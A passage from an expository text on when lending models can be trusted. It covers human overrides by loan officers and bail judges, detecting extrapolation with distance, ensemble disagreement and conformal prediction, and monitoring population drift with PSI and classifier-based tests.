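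The data also leave out every application that an officer rejected, because Chinese privacy rules forbid the company to keep them. Chen and colleagues reply that officers rarely reject an applicant whom the system approves, and that rejections by both don't affect the average. Liu suggests reporting how many such rejections there were. If they made up less than 5% of cases, the problem would be small, but at 20% or 30%, readers would need to be much more cautious about comparisons between different kinds of loans.

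Liu also proposes better tests. Chen and colleagues could compare officers' changes with how late the borrowers paid, or estimate how the risk of default depends on a loan's size and interest rate. They could also compare applicants just above and just below the system's approval threshold, since the system's estimates for them should be nearly identical.

### What officers knew and what they wanted

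The average effect at the Chinese lender is small and uncertain, but the differences between loans are larger. The table shows how much more or less the officers added, as a percentage of the amount lent, when each circumstance was present.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
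| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Decision fell in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Decision fell close to a holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for documents the system had already analysed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
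| Application came through an employee in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

The explanations of lawsuits and cash flow are the closest thing in these studies to Meehl's broken leg. In one case, a borrower's file showed debts that had risen for two years. The officer noted that the money had paid for renovating the family home and that the work was finished. As with the missing paychecks, the reason behind a recorded fact changed what it implied about the risk.

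Liu points out that the positive figures are probably too high. If officers approve doubtful applicants mainly when they hear something encouraging, the sample includes the encouraging stories that led to a loan but not the stories that failed to convince. The figures also describe associations, so a long comment may be a sign of a careful officer or an easy case, although Chen and colleagues compared loans by the same officer.

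Knowing more about a borrower does not guarantee a better lending decision. Loan officers from the borrower's hometown might have had better soft information, but they reduced profits, apparently because they were more lenient with people they felt connected to.

A change in pay in July 2024 provides further evidence about incentives. Until then, the company had not explicitly considered loan quality when evaluating officers, so they had good reason to focus on the number of approvals. Afterwards, it gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate over the previous 12 months. Gains were then larger where officers noted business prospects or family support, and losses were smaller where hometown ties or remote areas were involved. But losses grew where officers were tired, behind their colleagues or reluctant to trust the system. Since the new rules applied to everyone at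 once, something else that changed in mid-2024 could explain part of this.

Whether people help also depends on why a case is difficult. They seem most useful when a fact is missing from the file, and least useful when the file is full but hard to interpret. The slider helped with firms about which the machine had almost no information. Human underwriters did worst on complex car loans, and the Chinese officers did worst with borrowers who had several lenders. In those last two cases the model has plenty of hard information, but combining it is difficult.

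### Why one judge in ten beat the algorithm

Bail judges provide the best evidence on differences between people, because they all had the same kind of report and the same legal goal. The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups of judges were also similar in age, politics and experience. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

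To test what the judges were adding, Angelova and colleagues built a model of each judge's decisions. It predicted from the recorded facts whether the judge would release someone, so it captured her usual habits but not her reactions to anything else. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, which means that their departures from habit were mostly noise. The stronger judges did better than their models, so their departures must have contained useful information.

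The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to warning signs that the pretrial staff had noted in the report. In a survey, they rated race and other demographic facts as more important than the stronger judges did. The stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

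The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After a released defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. They saw other defendants as exceptions because of one memorable failure, which is the mistake Dawes, Faust and Meehl described.

If loan officers differ in the same way, giving them all the same freedom to override is a mistake. A lender could instead track each officer's overrides and give more freedom to those who do well. But even with hundreds of cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could seldom tell whether a particular judge was good, and most lenders would have to wait longer for outcomes. It may be more practical to allow overrides only when they are based on facts that someone can check.

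### Overrides during a shift

None of these studies was designed to test overrides during a shift, when the broken-leg argument is strongest. The bail data end on 16 March 2020, when the court stopped using the algorithm because the pandemic had ended in-person interviews. The slider experiment covered a short period and did not compare normal conditions with a downturn.

The study of the Chinese lender comes closest to testing whether officers were more useful where the system had less data, since the lender brought them back partly to serve businesses unlike its earlier clients. But the study covers only 2024, after the change, and does not compare the new kinds of clients with the old ones, so it can't show whether they were.

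The share of overrides that are right depends on how common real exceptions are, so people who do poorly in ordinary times may do well after a shift. The officer in the first example was right in only 15% of her overrides when 10 of 1,000 applicants were exceptions. If a shift made the model badly wrong about 500 of them, she would, with the same skill, correct 450 estimates and make 25 good ones worse, so about 95% of her overrides would be right.

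This calculation assumes that she stays as level-headed as before, and the weaker bail judges are a reason to doubt that. News of a recession could help her notice a real change, but it could also make her overreact and see exceptions in 40% of ordinary applicants. If the model were still right about all but 10 of the 1,000, she would then make 9 good corrections and 396 bad ones.

A shift has an advantage over ordinary exceptions because many borrowers share it. The lender can check once whether an employer has delayed its staff's pay, then apply the answer to everyone affected. Each officer only has to establish whether an applicant works there, which is much closer to verifying a broken leg than to judging someone's character. A single check also prevents 24 officers from reacting differently to the same news.

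A lender could test this by extending the slider design. When conditions change, it would let a random half of its officers override the model, hold the other half to the model's recommendations, and record the reason for each override before the outcome is known. But 10,000 overrides during one shutdown would still be evidence about a single event. If the officers all relied on the same promise of back pay, most of their overrides would turn out right or wrong together.

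## How can one tell that a model is extrapolating for one person?

Loan officers can correct a model only on the applications they review, and a busy lender can't review all of them closely. It would help to know which estimates are extrapolations, with few or no similar past cases behind them. The estimate alone doesn't show this, because a 20% risk based on 5,000 similar borrowers looks the same as one based on none.

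### The model's own confidence

One might expect a model to become less sure of itself as applicants become less familiar, but logistic regression becomes more sure. Suppose a lender fits a model with a single feature to borrowers who owe up to $60,000, and gets:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −4 + 0.05 × debt in thousands of dollars

The estimated risk of default is 4.7% for someone who owes $20,000, 27% for someone who owes $60,000, and 99.8% for a newly qualified doctor who owes $200,000. No borrower in the data owed nearly as much as the doctor, so the 99.8% estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the fitted trend continues at higher debts.

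Many neural networks have the same problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. As an input moves further in one direction, it eventually stays in a single region, where the same formula always applies. The gap between the scores for different outcomes then almost always keeps growing, and the network converts a large gap into a probability close to 1. Softening all the probabilities afterwards doesn't expose these cases, and neither does refusing to predict when confidence is low, because the network's confidence is high.

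The proof concerns inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't show how confident a network will be about an applicant whose debts are merely unusual. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, gives all outcomes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data. If the model predicts whether a borrower will default, that would be a risk of about 50%. A lender might recognise this as a sign that the model had little relevant data, but it would be a poor estimate where 5% of borrowers default.

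Decision trees sort borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions and give everyone in the same final group the same estimate. *Decision Trees*, part of the documentation for the scikit-learn software library, describes them as "not good at extrapolation" for this reason. If the last question is whether someone owes more than $50,000, a borrower who owes $55,000 and one who owes $700,000 might both get an estimate of 22%. For the second borrower, that estimate is less alarming than 99.8% but has just as little evidence behind it.

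More data of the same kind may not help a model extrapolate. *TabularMath* (2026) tested models on tables generated from school maths problems. Increasing the number of training rows from 128 to 2,048 raised the accuracy of TabPFN, a neural network designed for tables, by 22.5 percentage points on cases like those in the training data. On cases outside that range, accuracy rose by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

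### Distance from past borrowers

A lender can instead compare the applicant's file with the training data directly. The simplest check is whether each value lies within the range of past values, but this misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance catches them by taking into account how features vary together. For two features, measured in standard deviations from their averages as *z*₁ and *z*₂ and with correlation ρ, it is:

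*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose income and debt have a correlation of 0.8, because people who earn more can borrow more. Someone 2 standard deviations above average on both has *d*² = (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.4, so the distance is about 2.1. Someone equally high on debt but 2 standard deviations below average on income has *d*² = (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40, so the distance is about 6.3.

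| Applicant | Income | Debt | Distance ignoring the correlation | Mahalanobis distance | Past borrowers further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earner with large debts | +2 | +2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | About 11% |
| Low earner with large debts | −2 | +2 | 2.8 | 6.3 | About 2 in a billion |

The last column assumes that both features follow a normal distribution. The low earner's income and debt are each ordinary, since nearly 1 in 20 borrowers is at least that far from the average on income, and the same is true of debt. But the combination is rare, and a new doctor's file has the same combination.

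The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an applicant is from a single centre, which works poorly if the borrowers form separate clusters. If a lender's customers are all students or pensioners, a 45-year-old is close to the average age but unlike anyone in the data. A nearest-neighbour method avoids this by measuring the distance to the most similar past borrowers.

Ecologists use such a method to decide where they can trust maps predicted from a limited number of field samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define a model's "area of applicability" as the area in which its average error should be about the same as in cross-validation, where an analyst repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. Their method has four steps:

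1. Put all features on the same scale, and multiply each by its importance in the model.
2. Find the distance from the new case to the nearest training case.
3. Divide this by the average distance between training cases to get a dissimilarity index.
4. Calculate the same index for each training case, using only neighbours from other parts of the cross-validation. If the new case's index is higher than 95% of these values, it is outside the area.

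Meyer and Pebesma tested this in 972 simulations with known true values. Inside the area, the error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Outside it, errors were considerably larger. However, one nearby past borrower is enough to make an applicant look familiar on this index. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for this method, adds a measure of how many training cases are nearby.

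Chemists call the same idea the applicability domain. They use models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, and regulators sometimes accept these predictions. The OECD's principles (2004), agreed by its mostly rich member countries, list five things that should accompany such a model, including "a defined domain of applicability". The OECD's assessment framework (2023) still has this on its checklist. The domain has no single definition, and *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemistry, offers 11 ways to draw its boundary. One of them, the bounding box, only checks the range of each feature separately, so it would accept the low earner with large debts.

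Whether a case falls inside the applicability domain also depends on the threshold. In *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025), a model rated 18,992 candidate molecules as more than 99% likely to have a smell. Of these, 93% were inside the domain at the threshold derived from the training data, but only 56% at a stricter one. So a very confident prediction can still fall outside the domain, and an analyst has to decide how similar a case must be to the training data to count as inside.

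A lender with hundreds of features must also decide which ones count. Two applicants can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with default, and these differences can obscure the one that matters. Weighting features by their importance in the model helps, but a feature that was unimportant among past borrowers could be the one that makes a new group different.

### Disagreement between models

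One can also fit several models and compare their estimates. In an ensemble, each model learns from a different random sample of the data or starts from different random settings. If the data include many borrowers similar to the person, the models should give roughly the same estimate. With few similar borrowers, the data constrain the estimates less, so they can differ from model to model.

| Applicant | Estimates from five models | Average | Standard deviation |
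|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 18%, 19%, 20%, 21%, 22% | 20% | 1.4 points |
| Unfamiliar | 2%, 5%, 10%, 28%, 55% | 20% | 19.7 points |

The total uncertainty about whether someone will default has two parts. With *p*ₛ for the estimate from model *s* and *p̄* for the average:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) + variance of *p*ₛ

The total on the left side is 0.16 for both applicants. The first term on the right measures chance (aleatoric uncertainty), and the second measures disagreement, which stands for lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Disagreement makes up 0.1% of the total for the familiar applicant and 24% for the unfamiliar one.

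A Bayesian neural network does something similar within one model. It learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, and the analyst draws many sets of weights and compares their predictions. In *Calibrated Credit Intelligence*, Nayak (2026) proposes this for credit scoring, with high variance between the predictions as a reason to send an application to manual review.

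In a Gaussian process, uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The model assumes that similar people have similar risks, and that this similarity fades over a distance ℓ. In a common version, once the risk at one point is known exactly, the share of the original variance that remains at distance *d* is 1 − exp(−*d*²/ℓ²). At half of ℓ this is 22%, and at twice ℓ it is 98%, so the prediction is almost as uncertain as it would be with no data. This is desirable in a model of loan default. But the analyst has to choose ℓ or estimate it from past borrowers, and if risk changes more abruptly among new kinds of borrowers, the model will understate its uncertainty.

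All these methods measure how much predictions differ among the models chosen for comparison. Models that share an assumption can give similar predictions that are all wrong. Meyer and Pebesma illustrate this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. Outside the range of the data, every tree repeats its outermost value, so the spread between trees stays the same however far the new case is from the data. If a hundred trees are trained only on debts of up to $60,000, their predictions will vary no more for a debt of $700,000 than for one of $60,000. In the ovarian tumour study described earlier, refitting a single type of model likewise revealed only a small part of the disagreement between estimates.

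More data can also make disagreement less useful. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that with unlimited data of the familiar kind, all plausible versions of a model converge, so disagreement no longer distinguishes unfamiliar cases. When they trained a Bayesian image classifier on more pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, it became worse at detecting pictures of anything else. Similarly, a lender's ensemble trained on ten million salaried borrowers could agree about seasonal workers even if the training data included none.

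### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach and provides a guarantee. Instead of one probability, it gives each applicant a set of outcomes that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. The share of people whose set contains the true outcome is called the coverage. The method works with any model and, for a yes-or-no outcome, has three steps:

1. Take past borrowers whom the model has not learned from, such as 999 of them. Score each one by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A borrower with a 20% estimated risk scores 0.20 if she repaid and 0.80 if she defaulted.
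2. Sort the scores and find the 900th smallest. In general, with *n* borrowers, it is number 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new applicant, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than this threshold.

If the threshold is 0.70, the set includes any outcome with a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a 20% risk of default gets the set "repay", one with a 75% risk gets "default", and one with a 40% risk gets both. With a low enough threshold, some applicants would get an empty set.

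If the new applicant comes from the same population as the other 999, her score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case her set contains the true outcome. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce many sets that contain both outcomes.

However, the guarantee is about outcomes, so the set "repay" doesn't show whether the 20% risk estimate behind it is right. The guarantee is also an average over everyone. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants belong to a small group, and only 250 of their sets (50%) contain the true outcome. If 8,750 of the other 9,500 sets do (92.1%), overall coverage is still 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%.

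A group's worst possible coverage depends on its size. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in very large samples, coverage for a group that makes up a share π of the population can fall short of a 90% target by at most 0.1 × (1 − π)/π. That limit is 10 percentage points for half the population and 40 points for a fifth. For a group of 10% or less, it is the full 90 points, so all of the group's prediction sets could be wrong.

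Zhong and colleagues also measured shortfalls in coverage in forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease would progress. Standard methods covered the highest-risk group too rarely in 57 of 68 checks, although overall coverage was on target. The average shortfall was 6.1 points for groups defined by genetic risk or severity of illness, and about zero for groups defined by age, sex, race or education.

One remedy is to find a separate threshold for each group, but small groups may have too few past cases. Step 2 needs at least nine cases for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. With fewer, the strict rule is to include every possible outcome. Zhong and colleagues instead used the largest observed score, which gives a usable answer but covers a new case only with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), or 83% with five past cases. They could restore coverage for nearly every group by combining data across rounds of testing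 and widening the forecasts, in some cases to 2.5 times the ordinary width.

### Coverage of patients who died

People who have the outcome are often a small group themselves. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal prediction on 106,488 intensive-care patients from 82 American hospitals. The models used data from the first day to predict who would die in hospital, and the study set the thresholds at some hospitals and tested them at others. With boosted decision trees and one version of the method, the prediction sets included the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, close to the target of 90%. But they included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the method could nearly reach its target by being right about survivors.

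The table shows the results by predicted risk when each third of patients had its own threshold and when each third had separate thresholds for survival and death.

| Predicted risk of death | Survivors covered, one threshold per third | Deaths covered, one threshold per third | Deaths covered, separate thresholds for each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 90.5% | 0.0% | 91.6% |
| Middle third | 92.8% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
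| Highest third | 99.7% | 58.9% | 90.6% |

With a separate threshold for each third of predicted risk, coverage was close to 90% in every group, but the method missed every death in the two lower groups. In the lowest third, between 23 and 60 patients died in each test and more than 6,000 survived, so the deaths hardly affected average coverage. A warning would be most valuable for the patients who died, since the model had rated them as safe.

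Using a separate threshold for each outcome solved this problem, but the prediction sets for 63.7% of patients then included both survival and death. Such a set is always correct but gives a doctor no information.

Coverage of deaths also depended on the general level of the probabilities. When the researchers multiplied every patient's odds of death by four and reset the thresholds, it rose from 16.1% to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by four, it fell to 2.4%. Overall coverage and the ranking of patients barely changed both times. A base-rate correction multiplies the odds in the same way, so a lender that applies one could change which defaulters its sets cover without noticing a change in overall coverage.

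The guarantee no longer holds if the new cases come from a different population. In the intensive-care study, overall coverage stayed near 90% at new hospitals, but the hospitals were all part of one database and the differences between them may have been modest. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five models of kidney disease had coverage of 80% to 98% on held-back patients from their original dataset, but 21% to 25% on patients from a different source, used as a stress test.

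A model can rank people well and still be unreliable for a new population. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) predicted deaths from sepsis at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Some of its models ranked patients well, but their prediction sets contained the true outcome far less often than the intended 90% of the time. Setting the threshold for these sets with outcomes from the new hospital brought coverage close to the target, but a lender in the first month of a downturn does not yet have outcomes from the new conditions.

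### When to refer an applicant to a person

A lender that doubts an estimate can abstain, meaning that it leaves the decision to a loan officer. This makes sense when the expected cost of an automatic decision exceeds the cost of a review. Suppose a default costs the lender $2,000, turning away someone who would have repaid costs $500, and a review costs $200 and always finds the right answer. For an applicant with risk *p*:

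- approving automatically has an expected cost of $2,000 × *p*
- rejecting automatically has an expected cost of $500 × (1 − *p*)

A review costs less than approval if the risk is above 10%, and less than rejection if it is below 60%. The lender should therefore approve applicants below 10%, reject those above 60% and refer the rest for review. For an applicant with a 20% risk, approval and rejection each have an expected cost of $400, compared with $200 for a review.

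Real reviews are imperfect, as the evidence on overrides showed. If a review prevents only half of the expected loss, it saves at most $200 before subtracting the cost of the review, even for the applicant with a 20% risk. The lender would then gain nothing by referring anyone.

The rule also assumes that *p* is accurate. An applicant with a 3% estimate has an expected cost of $60 if approved, so the lender wouldn't refer her for review. But suppose her file is unlike any other, and the lender thinks there is an even chance that the 3% is wrong and that people like her default 30% of the time. Her average risk is then 16.5%, approval has an expected cost of $330, and a review is worthwhile. A lender can use distance and disagreement to spot such cases, but someone still has to estimate the 30% separately.

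### Who gets referred

Small groups seem likely to receive most of the referrals, because all of these methods flag people who have few similar cases in the data. Suppose a lender refers the 5% of applicants whose files are most unusual. If half of a group that makes up 1% of applicants is in that 5%, its members are 11 times as likely as other applicants to be reviewed.

Conformal prediction can have an even stronger effect. The lender has records of 200 midwives, 4 of whom defaulted. If it wants its prediction sets to include the true outcome for 90% of midwives who default, it needs at least nine past defaults by midwives. With only four, it has to include "default" in every midwife's set. The sets of about 90% of midwives who repay will also include "repay". Nearly all midwives would therefore get both outcomes and go to manual review, although they default less often than other borrowers.

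There is little direct evidence from lending on how referrals are distributed across groups. The closest evidence comes from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), who studied in *CCD* how well models for tabular data detect unusual cases. In their study, a detector should flag a new type of outcome but accept a familiar type from a new group, such as a new seller on a marketplace. Of 14 detectors, 13 rated familiar types from new groups as more unusual than the same types from known groups.

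In one gesture dataset, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar groups, 0.76 for a gesture it had never seen, and 0.51 for known gestures from new groups. A rule that referred the least confident cases would therefore have picked out the new groups before the new gesture. Distance was much better at finding the new gesture, but it also flagged ordinary cases from new groups.

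Ordinary tests miss this problem because a random split of the data puts members of every group in both the training and the test set. When Wu and colleagues instead tested eight detectors on new groups, the detectors' AUC (here the chance that a truly new type gets a higher score than a familiar one) fell by 5 to 16 points. Their remedy is to leave whole groups out of the training data in turn, measure how unusual the members of those groups then appear, and judge new cases against those measurements. Across 14 datasets, the method raised the AUC by 7.4 points compared with a nearest-neighbour method tuned to tolerate new groups. A lender could do the same with occupations, for example by leaving out midwives to measure how unusual an ordinary midwife appears when the training data contains none.

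Referral to an officer gives a second chance to applicants the model would wrongly reject, but it subjects those the model would have approved to delay, more paperwork and the officer's prejudices. A lender should therefore record how often it refers each group and what happens to the people it refers.

### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

The most serious criticism of these methods is that they don't measure whether an input comes from a different population. Li and colleagues argue that distance methods measure whether the model represents an input as atypical, while confidence measures how uncertain the model is between the outcomes it was trained to predict. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because its training didn't require the features that distinguish aeroplanes.

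Their experiments support this. They trained an image model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance. They also tested common measures of confidence across 14 larger models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones were accepted too. Combining distance with confidence did not reliably help. Training a model to give low confidence on a collection of odd images often improved detection, but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 points.

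These tests used images and text. A lender's problem differs because borrowers can only repay or default, so there is no third outcome like the aeroplane to discover. Whether an applicant comes from a "different population" matters only if the estimate is wrong for her. This makes the criticism more pressing, because a detector can find unusual people and still miss bad estimates.

| | Estimate roughly right | Estimate badly wrong |
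|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary file** | Most applicants | A hotel manager in the first month of a travel ban |
| **Unusual file** | A rich applicant with an odd mix of accounts, who is as safe as the model predicts | A new doctor with $200,000 of debt |

The lender needs to separate the columns of this table. Distance can separate the rows, and how well that works as a substitute varies. In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026), both the predictions and the model's margins of error became less reliable as materials became less like the training data. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review, describes a nearest-neighbour measure that tracked both the models' errors and how much the models disagreed.

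*A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026), an engineering study, found a looser connection between sparse data and error. It predicted how far the strength of thin metal shells falls short of theory, and sorted its test cases by how few similar shells were in the training data. Most errors were small even in the fifth of cases with the fewest similar shells, though a few of the largest errors also occurred there. This may be partly because the same physical laws apply to familiar and unfamiliar shells. There is less reason to expect the pattern between debt and default to continue in new groups.

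Techniques designed to detect unusual inputs generally do less well at detecting wrong predictions, according to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026). *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats these as separate tasks that a reliable system has to handle together.

A lender can check whether its own model predicts less accurately for people who are further from the training data. It would sort past loans left out of training into, say, five bands by distance, then compare the predicted and actual default rates in each. If the model predicted 8% in the furthest band and 15% defaulted, the lender has reason to review unusual applications. If the two rates match in every band, reviewing people because they are unusual would waste money and needlessly burden small groups. However, the check covers only approved borrowers, and the most unusual applicants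 may be the ones the lender has always rejected.

These checks don't help with the hotel manager, because distance, disagreement and conformal sets all depend only on the applicant's file and past data. Two people with identical files always get identical results. If the file omits a fact that matters, such as a shutdown delaying the applicant's pay, it looks just like thousands of earlier files. The distance is close to zero, the models agree because they all learned from the same incomplete records, and the conformal set looks like anyone else's. A sudden rise in the number of such files might still stand out in the population as a whole.

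## How can one tell that the whole population has changed?

Even if no single file looks unusual, a lender can compare this month's applicants as a group with the people its model was trained on. The most direct check would compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but actual defaults take a long time to appear. A borrower usually counts as a defaulter after missing three payments within 12 months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). If a lender approves 100 people in January with an average risk of 5%, it must wait until the following January to see whether about five of them defaulted. Because of the same delay, even the newest loans usable for training are already a year old when a lender puts a model into use, according to *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025). Lenders therefore start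 by monitoring applicants' features and scores, which they have right away.

### The population stability index

The most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides applicants into bands, by score or by a feature such as income, and compares each band's share of new applicants with its share of old ones:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

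Suppose the riskiest band grows from 10% to 20% of applicants, while the rest shrink from 90% to 80%:

0.10 × ln(0.20/0.10) − 0.10 × ln(0.80/0.90) = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081

By the usual rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The change here would not trigger a warning. But if 17.4% of people in the riskiest band default and 2.4% of the others do, the default rate among applicants has risen from 3.9% to 5.4%.

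A label shift can be even harder to notice. When the base rate doubled in the earlier example, the share of applicants with estimates of 10% or more rose only from 17.25% to 19.5%. The PSI for that change is 0.003.

The rule of thumb also doesn't account for the number of applicants and bands, which du Pisanie and colleagues list among its main faults. With ten equal bands and 100 new applicants, the PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance more than a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants, it rarely exceeds 0.002 by chance. If a band is empty in one period but not in the other, as when a lender receives its first application from a midwife, the PSI is infinite.

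A small group can change a lot without affecting the PSI much. If translators go from 1% to 2% of applicants, the PSI is 0.007. One alternative that du Pisanie and colleagues discuss uses the largest relative change in any band, which is 100% here. But that measure reacts strongly to chance in small groups. A lender that expects 10 translators among 1,000 applicants could easily get 13, a rise of 30%.

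An alarm can go off even when the applicants have not changed. Suppose a model treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk, and a new lender then checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign. Every file now contains an extra enquiry, although nobody has become a worse borrower.

### Two-sample and classifier tests

A two-sample test calculates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one if both groups came from the same population. With 10,000 applicants in each period, the rise from 17.25% to 19.5% is about four standard errors, so chance would almost never produce it. The test detects this change, which the PSI misses, but in large samples it also detects changes that don't matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, so a standard test would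 reject the hypothesis that the population is stable.

Testing one feature at a time can miss new combinations. If large debts used to belong mostly to high earners and now belong mostly to low earners, the distributions of income and debt may each be the same as before. A kernel test instead compares applicants' whole files. It measures how similar old files are to each other, new files to each other, and old files to new ones. If files resemble others from their own period more than those from the other period, the population has changed. To find out how large a difference chance can produce, the analyst shuffles the files between the two periods many times and repeats the calculation.

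The classifier test turns the comparison into a prediction problem:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new applicants, and split each group in half.
2. Train a model on one half to tell old applicants from new ones.
3. Test it on the other half. If it is right significantly more than 50% of the time, the two populations differ.

The classifier also ranks applicants by how new they look, so an analyst can read the files at the top of the list.

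In *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of these methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered two collections of small images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing some images of one class. The table shows how often each test detected a change.

| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output of the prediction model | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
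| Each pixel separately | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kernel test on whole images | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Classifier test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

In tests on images, monitoring the model's own outputs was the best way to detect a change. Lenders can do this easily because they already have the scores. Removing images of one class, which changes the base rates, was among the hardest changes to detect. The test on the model's outputs caught it 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% of the time with 1,000.

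Rabanser and colleagues also found a significant difference between the training and test images of a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes leaned slightly differently, but it did not harm the predictions. They suggest having someone label the cases that look least like the training data and checking the model's answers against those labels to tell whether a change is harmful. This is quick for images of digits, but nobody can label a loan application until the borrower has repaid or defaulted.

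A test can also fail because of the columns it includes. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial changes into 137.5 million records from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol and ran five tests on them. The test that checked each column separately raised an alarm at every point, whether or not anything had changed, because columns resembling identification numbers always differed between the samples. When the inserted changes were large, a kernel test detected 80% of the affected stretches of data and raised false alarms in only 3% of the others.

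### Tests based on disagreement

A lender mostly wants to know about changes that make its predictions worse. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, look for such changes with a method called the Detectron:

1. Train additional models that fit the past cases as well as the current model does, but disagree with it about as many new cases as possible.
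2. Do the same with a batch of past cases that the current model has not seen.
3. Raise an alarm if the models manage to disagree clearly more often about the new cases.

As in an ensemble, the models' predictions can differ only slightly for applicants who resemble past borrowers, but they can differ much more when, for example, many new applicants are doctors with far larger debts than anyone in the old data.

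Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, compared the Detectron with other tests and with their own method, D3M. D3M also measures disagreement, but it draws the alternative predictions from a single Bayesian model, so it doesn't need the training data once the model is in use. The table shows how often four of the tests detected two changes known to reduce accuracy: a move to different hospitals and a newly collected set of photographs.

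| Test | 10 heart patients | 50 heart patients | 50 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | 9% | 27% | 5% |
| Classifier test | 15% | 98% | 4% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 83% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 74% |

The tests allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, so with 10 patients the kernel test did no better than raising alarms at random. The disagreement tests had a large advantage on the photographs, where the change was subtle. D3M's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients.

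Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and applied it to later patients. Its accuracy hardly changed, and D3M correctly raised few alarms. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) improved the Detectron's results on heart patients by changing the formula that rewards models for disagreeing.

Disagreement tests assume that people with the same file keep the same risk. Ginsberg and colleagues write that covariate shift is the only kind of shift one can identify without outcomes. These tests would therefore miss the change in hotel managers' risk in the first month of a travel ban.

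### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

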